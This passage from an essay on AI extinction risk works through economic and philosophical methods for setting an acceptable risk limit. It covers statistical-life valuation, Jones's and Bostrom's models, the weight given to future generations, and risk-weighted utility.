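The proof of Harsanyi's theorem shows why this happens. Each parent's utility already includes the daughter's welfare once, so if both parents have a weight of 1, her welfare has a weight of 2 before society considers her own preferences. Reducing that to 1 would require giving her preferences a weight of −1, but the weak Pareto rule excludes negative weights. With equal weights for the parents, the lowest weight society can give her preferences is zero, which still counts her welfare twice and gives a limit of 33.3%. So equal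 weight for everyone's own welfare is incompatible with ex ante Pareto in this family. If the issue were money, the parents could give to their daughter until they no longer wanted to give more, as Bergstrom assumes, but they can't give her years of their lives.

Dworkin's argument seems strongest when people disagree. If a popular citizen and an unpopular one want different things, filtering protects the unpopular one from being outweighed by other people's affection for the popular one. When everyone wants the same thing, nobody needs that protection, so the case for overriding them has to rest on something other than fairness between them. Someone who still prefers to filter can say that the Pareto rule should apply only to personal preferences. The theorem then holds for the filtered utilities, and the family's refusal at 35% does not count.

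Double counting is also a poor reason to exclude the wish that humanity survive. That wish gives no living person's welfare extra weight, whereas the non-swimmers' votes gave each swimmer more influence than other citizens had. The wish does reduce the influence of citizens who don't share it, but so does any strong preference about a shared outcome, including a preference for getting rich. A government could therefore leave out affection and dislike between citizens and keep their wishes about humanity as a whole. With h = 100 for both Ana and Ben, the limit is then 6.25%, compared with 12.5% if the government counts only their own lives.

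## Adding up what living people would pay to avoid extinction

When a government agency weighs a risk of death, it usually estimates what people would pay for safety, adds up the payments and compares the total with the cost, rather than asking people for the highest risk they would accept. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to extinction. Because it measures everything in dollars, nobody seems to have to choose weights for Ana and Ben.

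### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year and would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one life on average. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Economists estimate it from surveys or from behavior, such as how much extra pay workers require to take dangerous jobs.

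The shortcut is to use the same value of a statistical life for extinction. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that adds up to about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. If these payments cover only people's own risk, they avoid the double counting of altruism described in the last section.

The shortcut also implies a limit on the risk society should accept. The catastrophe costs Americans 340 million × $10 million = $3,400 trillion. If a successful AI is worth G trillion dollars to them, they should accept a risk of up to G/(G + 3,400), which is the formula for a personal limit with dollars in place of utilities. An AI worth $1 million to each American would justify a risk of up to about 9%.

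### Whose dollars count

Suppose a policy changes person i's expected utility by a small amount ΔUᵢ, and one more dollar would raise it by λᵢ, their marginal utility of income. The policy is then worth ΔUᵢ/λᵢ dollars to them, and the total over everybody is

Σ (1/λᵢ) ΔUᵢ

*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich 2013) proves that adding up what people would pay gives Harsanyi's sum with each person's utility weighted by 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the utility person i gets from an extra dollar. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, so a rich person's utility gets a larger weight. The weight is proportional to consumption if γ is 1 and to consumption squared if γ is 2.

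The choice of weights can determine the social limit. When γ was 2 and an AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, the limit was about 55% for a person with a quarter of average consumption and about 3% for a person with four times the average. If their utilities get equal weight, their joint limit is 28%. With dollar weights, the richer person's utility counts 256 times as much as the poorer person's, and their joint limit is 3.4%.

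Adding up what people would pay is equivalent to Harsanyi's sum only for small changes. Harsanyi's weights are fixed, but the weights implied by adding up dollars change whenever a policy changes people's incomes, as a successful AI would.

In practice, agencies use a single VSL for rich and poor. Adler and colleagues report strong public resistance to varying it. An agency even rejected a higher figure for airline passengers, who would have paid for the rule and benefited from it. But a single VSL can make poorer people pay more for safety than it is worth to them. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 1, if the average person's VSL is $10 million, someone who consumes half as much has a VSL of about $4.4 million. An agency that uses $10 million would make this person pay up to $1,000 for a safety measure worth $440 to them. If everyone affected were in the same position, the agency would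 be overriding a unanimous preference.

A government could instead add up welfare. The next table uses the utility function with γ = 2 to compare the value of a year of life at three levels of consumption.

| Consumption | Value in money (years of average consumption) | Value in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 1.25 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the average | 26 | 6.5 |

The richest person's life is worth 21 times as much as the poorest person's when measured in money, but only 30% more when measured in utility. Adler and colleagues also consider rules that give extra weight to people who are badly off, and show that under some of these rules a poor person's safety counts for more than a rich person's.

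Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, ask what people would agree to before they knew whether they would be rich or poor. In their model, people would agree to spend somewhat more on protecting richer lives, because money makes life better, but the difference would be much smaller than the payments imply. The remedy is to multiply each payment by the payer's expected marginal utility of income. This cancels the 1/λᵢ and restores an equally weighted sum of utilities, so the government again has to compare one person's utility with another's.

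### Jones's estimate

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked what risk society should accept. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will develop the AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He mentions Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States lost about 4% of GDP while limiting a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people it threatened.

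In the model, one average person stands for everybody. An extinction risk δ arrives once, at the end of a period of T years. During the period the person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where V is the utility of the rest of life after the period and β discounts it to the present. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar of consumption, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. If s is the share of income spent on safety, we can rewrite this as

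s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the last factor is the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a VSL of $10 million and average consumption of $56,000, that factor is about 180. With η = 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so Jones suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

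To get a more exact answer, he assumes that spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk δ₀ is 1%. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of this risk, which he sets at half. He chooses α so that spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the removable risk, also half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The period is ten years, γ is 2, and he gives future people no weight. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

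| Assumption changed | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present one, and each member has twice as much life ahead as the average living person, which triples what is at stake.

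Jones also gives an approximate formula:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

WTP is what the person would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's income. If we subtract the ten years that will have passed and discount the rest, a life is worth about 120 years' consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. Subtracting 1/(ξ × T) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2 leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP. This is far above the exact answer of 15.8% because the approximation ignores how quickly returns diminish and how much people would mind losing so much consumption. Under the formula, society should spend nothing when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1, and in the baseline it is 3.

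Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk without spending ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. The average recommendation was to spend 8.1% of GDP. The recommendation was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved very little. When the model included one future generation, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs recommending zero fell to 15%.

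### A problem with the units

The baseline result can't be right as it stands. By Jones's own figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, so removing two thirds of it is worth 40%. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years removes only that two thirds and costs 158% of one year's GDP, about four times what it is worth.

The mismatch arises because the paper measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the consumption that people give up over ten years as if they gave it up for one. If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys a benefit worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%.

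The risk and the value of life enter the formula only as a product, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. This makes it easy to reinterpret the results for a ten-year period. The 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Against a 1% risk, the variant with one future generation gives about 2.7% instead of 29.5%. By a rough calculation, more than four fifths of the random runs would recommend zero. (These corrected figures do not appear in the paper.)

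The case for spending more therefore depends heavily on how much the first dollars achieve, which the paper doesn't measure. In an interview with Gilson (2026), published by Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that would be about $9,000 for every American, which is worth paying if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% might easily believe the spending would do that, but it couldn't if the risk is only 0.1%, which is less than the required reduction.

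### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the total cost at less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume the measures would reduce the probability of such an event over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

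With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average, out of a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley value these at $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefits goes to Americans alive today.

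These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the case for spending much more doesn't depend on giving weight to people who are not yet born.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Under Jones's baseline formula, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points. The two calculations cover different dangers, but their results differ mainly because Shulman and Thornley assume each dollar reduces risk by about twenty times as much.

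Their total also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and they expect the work on AI to cost at most $10 billion. With their cautious VSL and discount rate, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk that AI kills everyone by about 1 in 120,000. That is a very small reduction to require, and it seems to me the most persuasive part of the argument, though it doesn't show that every American should give up a large share of their income.

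### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the VSL from tiny risks. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the risk reductions in many surveys are too small to mean much to respondents, whose answers may therefore not reflect their real preferences. Even a perfectly estimated VSL is a price for a small change in risk. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, gives this as a reason to doubt that preventing 100,000 Covid deaths was worth $1 trillion.

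The error grows with the risk, and its direction depends on whether people are paying to avoid the risk or being compensated for accepting it. For the average person with γ = 2, whose life is worth six times their lifetime consumption, the table gives three amounts at various risks of death, each as a share of lifetime consumption.

| Risk of death | VSL times risk | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would take to accept it |
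|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

People can't pay more than they have to avoid a risk, but there is no such limit on the compensation they could demand for accepting it. Because utility has a ceiling, no finite amount is enough compensation for a risk above one in seven. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* claims that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. That can be true of the compensation they would demand, but not of what most people could pay, since few have $10 million.

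Deploying a dangerous AI means accepting a risk, so the relevant measure is compensation, and the last column is the inverse of the personal limit. An AI that triples consumption compensates this person for a risk of exactly 10%. The VSL shortcut can make the acceptable risk far too high. If an AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, the gain under the shortcut is worth nine lifetimes' consumption and the loss of life six, which gives a limit of 9/15, or 60%, while each person's own limit is 13%. In a society of identical people, a government using the shortcut could therefore deploy this AI at a risk of 50% even though everyone objected.

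### People who may die anyway

Willingness to pay also depends on how much danger a person is already in. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for money, so they will spend much of it on a small chance of survival. In one of their examples, a person with a wealth of 50 and a 25% risk of death would pay 15.7 to cut the risk by 6.25 percentage points. With the same utility function, a person whose whole risk is 6.25% would pay 13.7 to remove it, and a person with a 95% risk would pay 33.4 for a cut of the same size. A second effect works in the opposite direction, because paying more makes a person poorer, and each further dollar then matters more to them.

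Pratt and Zeckhauser want society to correct for the dead-anyway effect when taxpayers buy treatment for a few patients, because the patients value their own money at almost nothing while the taxpayers' money is still worth as much as before. But if everyone faces an 80% risk of extinction, everyone's savings are worth less, so it makes sense for society to spend more of them on survival. According to *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the effect depends on the absence of markets for life insurance and annuities, and no such markets could exist for extinction.

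Bequests also matter, because leaving money to heirs makes dying in a car crash less bad for a person and lowers what they would pay for safety. In an example from Adler and colleagues, the utility of wealth c is √c for a living person and half of that for a dead one. If the heirs die as well, the bequest is worth nothing, and the person's loss is twice as large. In that example, a VSL of $10 million from traffic risks would become $20 million for extinction. The grief that extinction would spare people, discussed in the last section, lowers the figure.

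### What governments pay to stop asteroids

The shortcut assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, tests this assumption against US spending on asteroid defence. Like a misaligned AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects all the others.

Chevalier estimates that the chance of an asteroid killing all or a large part of the American population is about 2.4 in a million per year. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. She guesses that this and related work halved the risk, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a cost of at most about $3 billion. For 340 million people, that is about 4,080 lives saved on average, or roughly $0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in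 Jones's paper is $7.5 million.

The estimate is rough. Chevalier points out that the implied value of a life would be higher if spending has diminishing returns, if the mission did better than NASA expected, or if we include the continuing cost of watching for asteroids. It would be lower if we counted protection beyond the first ten years. Counting people in other countries lowers it much further, to about $50,000 per life if the largest impacts, which have a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year, would kill all eight billion people.

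Chevalier offers several explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may care a great deal but find very small probabilities hard to judge, in which case politicians feel little pressure to spend. Countries may also hope that others will pay. The last problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its AI industry gives others a reason to press ahead.

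The hope that others will pay can't explain much of why the $0.75 million figure is so low, since it counts only American lives and the United States did most of the work itself. Americans don't seem indifferent either, since only 9% in a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The most likely of her explanations seems to be that people have trouble with small probabilities. It is also the least useful for setting a limit on AI risk, because a risk of 1% or 10% is much easier to grasp than one of 2.4 in a million. If people did value a life lost in an extinction at only a tenth of the usual figure, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans instead of $34 trillion.

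## Including people who are not yet born

So far, society has included only the people alive when the government decides. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover them. It adds up the utilities of a fixed list of people, each of whom ranks every lottery. Suppose Eve will be born in 2080 if humanity survives. She has no preferences today, so a rule about unanimous preferences can't include her. If the catastrophe happens, she never exists, so she has no utility in that outcome.

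A government can get round Eve's lack of preferences by asking which prospects would be better for her. It then has to choose an attitude to risk on her behalf, and the choice matters a great deal. Jones's three citizens differ only in γ, but the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept from an AI that brings infinite consumption ranges from 2.6% to 93%.

"Eve" also has to mean whoever fills a certain place in the population, rather than a particular person. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large policy changes who meets whom and when, and therefore who is born. After a few generations, a world with powerful AI and a world without it would have almost no inhabitants in common. So when we say that the AI is better for Eve, we are comparing two different people's lives. The Pareto rule can't support that comparison because it applies only when each person is compared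 with themselves, so we need a rule that treats people as interchangeable.

### The value of an added life

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson extended utilitarianism to changing populations with a number they call the critical level, c. Society adds up u − c over everyone who ever lives, where u is a person's lifetime utility. A life above c makes the total larger, and a life below it makes the total smaller. People alive today exist in every outcome, so subtracting c for them lowers every total by the same amount and affects no choice. Eve contributes a − c if the AI goes well, s − c if the government never deploys it, and nothing if the catastrophe happens. Her limit is

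p* = (a − s) / (a − c)

This is the formula for a personal limit with c in place of d. We could add 50 to all three of Ana's utilities without changing her limit. Adding 50 to Eve's utilities leaves the limit unchanged only if we also add 50 to c, and we can't learn the value of c from anyone's choices between gambles on their own life.

Suppose γ = 2 and an AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives. Under the utility function we used earlier, a year of Eve's life is worth 7 with the AI and 6 without it, assuming that without the AI she would consume as much as the average American does today.

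| Critical level (per year of life) | Consumption at which an added life counts for nothing | Eve's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a seventh of the American average | 14.3% |
| 3 | a quarter | 25% |
| 5 | half | 50% |
| 6 | the average | 100% |

In the last row, a future full of lives like the average American's adds nothing to the total, so Eve does not add to society's loss if the gamble fails.

A critical level of zero gives total utilitarianism, on which every life worth living makes the world better. An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is then better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson avoid this with a positive critical level, but that counts some lives worth living as a loss. If the level were set at the wellbeing of someone who consumes half the American average, the births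 of most people now alive would have made the world worse.

Many people would rather say that adding a person is neither good nor bad, but Broome explains in *Weighing Lives* (2004) why that is hard to maintain. If Eve's absence were exactly as good as both her life at 6 and her life at 7, then by transitivity the two lives would be equally good, but the life at 7 is better. So at most one level of utility can be neutral. Broome concludes that there is one, though it is vague which level it is.

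Another option is to give up completeness and say that lives within some band are neither better nor worse than no life, nor equally good. With a band from 0 to 5, society refuses the gamble above for Eve's sake when the risk is over 50%, accepts it when the risk is under 14%, and does not rank the two options in between. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because combining it with something definitely bad, such as a loss to living people, can give a result that is also neither better nor worse.

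In 2020 David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem that treats non-existence as a condition a person might be in. They list everyone who might ever live and apply a single ranking of individual prospects to all of them. Their axioms then imply that society ranks policies as they would appear to someone with an equal chance of being anybody on the list, including the people who never exist. This is close to the view of Harsanyi's impartial observer. The theorem does not assume all the axioms of expected utility. The individual ranking must still place non-existence somewhere among the possible lives, so the theorem does not settle the critical level.

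### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom avoids that choice by counting only existing people. In his simplest model, he compared 40 expected years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 after a successful launch, and the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe came out at 97%. He says that the paper examines one moral perspective, that he leaves the one including future generations for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

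The 97% is the limit when the only alternative is never to launch. Most of the paper concerns waiting, since safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe. Living people's life expectancy is highest if society launches as soon as

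p ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below this level, society should launch now. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to four rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Limit for launching now | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 20 months |

If the risk never falls, the formula again gives 97%. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and does not take long when it is very fast.

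Bostrom then calculates that if the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year lowers the limit for launching now from 19% to 15%. If life after success is also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 25%. Even an infinitely good life would raise it only to 34%, because people who expect a very good life also have a strong reason to improve their chance of getting it.

Bostrom also allows each extra year to be worth less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk when the alternative is never to launch falls only to 93%. But someone with this curvature would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years. He says few people would take such a gamble at 50%, and many would probably refuse it at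 40% too.

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, and slows down when they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can test the system during the pause, they should let the results determine the launch date, launching soon after a series of passes and waiting longer after a series of failures. Giving priority to people who are badly off shortens the wait, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

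The waits Bostrom calculates are probably too short even for living people. His model's yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model has the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate for the coming year, the highest acceptable risk for launching now is about 6% instead of 19%, if the risk falls by 10% a year.

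Bostrom remarks that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which raises another difficulty. An AI certain to kill a random 95% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then pass his test, because each person could expect 70 years (5% of 1,400), more than the 40 they would expect without it. If people care only about their own years, this AI is equivalent under the ex ante Pareto rule to one with a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, since each person's prospects are the same. Anyone who finds the first AI unacceptable needs to explain why the second is different or lower the limit for both.

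In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and mostly measures well-being, which differs from people's actual preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He acknowledges that Bostrom openly restricts the analysis to existing people, but holds him responsible for publishing this half of it first.

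Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a rule would protect people against a planner who misjudges their preferences, but it would not give future people any influence.

### Future people's share of the limit

Once a government has chosen a critical level, future people count toward the social limit in the same way as everyone else. Each adds a gain, a − s, to the numerator and a stake, a − c, to the denominator. If there are many of them, the social limit will be close to their own limit, which depends on what happens if the government does not deploy now.

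Suppose a successful AI gives everyone 1,400 years, and set the critical level at zero. Without any AI, living people have 40 years left and future people live for 80. Alternatively, society could launch a safe AI after everyone now alive has died. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the delay costs each future person on average one of their 1,400 years. (It might cost so little because most of them would be born after the later launch.)

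| Future people for each living person | Limit if the alternative is no AI ever | Limit if the alternative is a safe launch later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 96% | 49% |
| 10 | 95% | 9% |
| 100 | 94% | 1% |

At today's birth rate, 100 future people for each living person amounts to about 6,000 years of births. If the alternative is no AI ever, including future people hardly changes the acceptable probability of catastrophe, because they would gain almost as much from success as living people would. If a safe launch is possible later, each future person risks 1,400 years to gain one, so the acceptable probability for them alone is 0.07%.

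The low limits assume that a later launch is certain to happen and will be safe. Bostrom warns that a pause might turn into a permanent ban. With 100 future people for each living person, a 10% chance of a permanent ban raises the limit in the last row from 1% to about 10%. A 5% chance that some other disaster wipes out humanity during the wait would instead raise it to 6%. So people who agree about the importance of future generations can still disagree about the limit, because they disagree about how likely a delay is to end in a safe launch.

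The limit also falls sharply if a later launch is safer but not completely safe. Suppose the risk declines by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, and future people lose nothing by waiting. The limit for launching now is then 19% if only living people count, 10% with one future person for each living person, 2% with ten, and 0.2% with a hundred. These figures extend Bostrom's formula and do not appear in his paper.

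### Jones's limits with less discounting

Jones always compares using the AI with never using it. His planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, so the discount rate determines how much those people count. In the earlier results, the future lost weight at 2% a year, the sum of his 1% net discount rate and the 1% death rate. He also tried a net rate of −0.45%, which lowers the total to 0.55%. The table shows his limits for an AI that brings infinite consumption.

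| γ | No change in mortality, standard discounting | No change in mortality, less discounting | Half the mortality, standard discounting | Half the mortality, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If the AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable probability of catastrophe. People expect consumption to grow by 2% a year without the AI, so most people in the far future will be near the ceiling on utility. They would gain very little from the AI, but a catastrophe would take away everything they have. As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable probability.

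When the AI also halves mortality, the limit rises above 90% even at γ = 3. The total rate falls to 0.05%, and the future becomes worth about eleven times as much as without the AI. If the planner does not discount at all, Jones's numbers imply a birth rate of 0.45%, so the population shrinks by 0.55% a year without the AI and by only 0.05% with it. Without the AI, the total number of years that people will ever live is about 182 for each person alive today. With it, the total is 2,000, about eleven times as many. The planner accepts a risk of about 91% because the AI would nearly stop the population from shrinking.

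That is a strange reason to risk extinction, since a society with a falling population could first try to raise its birth rate. Jones notes that with a fixed birth rate, lower mortality means permanently faster population growth, but he thinks this is not important. To show why, he gives another example, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. If the AI doubles that time and the planner does not discount, the limit is 50%. That is still high but far below 91%, so the assumption about births seems to matter. The 50% limit is probably the better guide to what longer lives are worth, because in this example the AI does not change how many people are born. It still depends on there being no other way to lengthen lives and no safer AI later.

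### Whether a democracy should count them

A government that gave every future person full weight might demand large sacrifices from its citizens. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it might pay researchers high salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. To fund this, it might cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive living people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley argue that citizens would not put up with this, so no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

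Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for living people, and count future people only through what citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If every American would pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. They think this would be enough to build extensive refuges where some people could survive a disaster. The proposal avoids the double counting that misled Alice and Bob about the larger apartment, because future people will not have to pay for the refuges.

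Citizens who share this concern accept a lower limit for AI, as do people who care about their descendants. But $5 a year is a small amount. A person whose value of a statistical life is $10 million would pay the same to cut their own risk of death by one in two million. Shulman and Thornley hope people will pay more once they have heard the arguments. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose future life would be much better than today's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade the public, but it also means a limit based on citizens' concern could change a lot with the wording of a question.

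Shulman and Thornley also argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future people full weight. Many of the best measures are already worth their cost because they protect living people, and further measures achieve less because the earlier ones have already reduced the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's prospects. The total risk is 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

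This is a good argument about spending on prevention, where living and future people mostly want the same things. It doesn't apply to the decision to deploy an AI when society could launch a safe one later, because living people can then gain a great deal from a risk that is bad for everyone who comes after them. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe was 97% counting only living people and 1% counting everybody.

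The main objection to counting the unborn through citizens' payments is that the people with the most at stake have no voice. In the same way, a town that pollutes a river could count the people downstream only as far as its own residents felt sorry for them. We wouldn't call that fair, even if the residents voted for it. Shulman and Thornley reply that people who care about the far future have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a reputation for wanting to sacrifice the present generation would leave them without influence, which would be worse for future generations too. These are good reasons for campaigners to accept the compromise, but they don't show that it gives the right limit, because the objection is that we shouldn't rely on citizens' preferences alone.

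A government could instead give the unborn as much total influence as the living, however many people will be born. In the example with a safe later launch, the limit would then be about 49%, halfway between 97% and almost zero. Living people would keep a large say in a decision about their own lives, but each future person would count for less the more future people there were.

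## People who do not follow expected utility

Every limit so far, whether for Ana, Jones's citizens or the unborn, rests on the assumption that people rank gambles by expected utility. Many people don't, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 with two choices, which textbooks usually put in dollars. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the payment depends on the number.

| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
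|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A, the sure million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, since they will probably win nothing either way and D pays five times as much. No set of utilities fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of x. Then A has a higher expected utility than B only if 0.11x is more than 0.10, and D has a higher expected utility than C only if 0.11x is less than 0.10.

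On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. The other 89 tickets pay the same amount under both options in each choice, so by the independence axiom they should not affect which option a person prefers. Economists call this requirement the sure-thing principle when a problem lists the possible states of the world, such as which ticket comes up.

### A separate measure of caution

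*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) uses a theory of rational choice that allows such preferences. The theory adds to utilities and probabilities a risk function r, which describes how much a person cares about the better possibilities compared with the worse ones. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each improvement in utility above that, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1 and never fall as q rises. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², an improvement with an even chance counts for only a quarter of its value, so the person is cautious.

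In Buchak's example, someone can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify the move. With r(q) = q² its value is

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

and the person stays. The same function produces Allais's choices. If $1 million is worth half as much as $5 million, A is worth 0.500 and B 0.495, while C is worth 0.006 and D 0.010.

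In the AI gamble, the worst outcome is d, and there is one possible improvement, a − d, with probability 1 − p. Deploying is therefore worth d + r(1 − p)(a − d), and the person should deploy only if

r(1 − p) ≥ (s − d) / (a − d)

The right-hand side is 1 − p*, where p* is the personal limit under expected utility. With r(q) = q², the new limit is 1 − √(1 − p*). Ana's limit falls from 20% to 10.6% and Ben's from 5% to 2.5%. Small limits fall by about half because q² changes about twice as fast as q when q is near 1.

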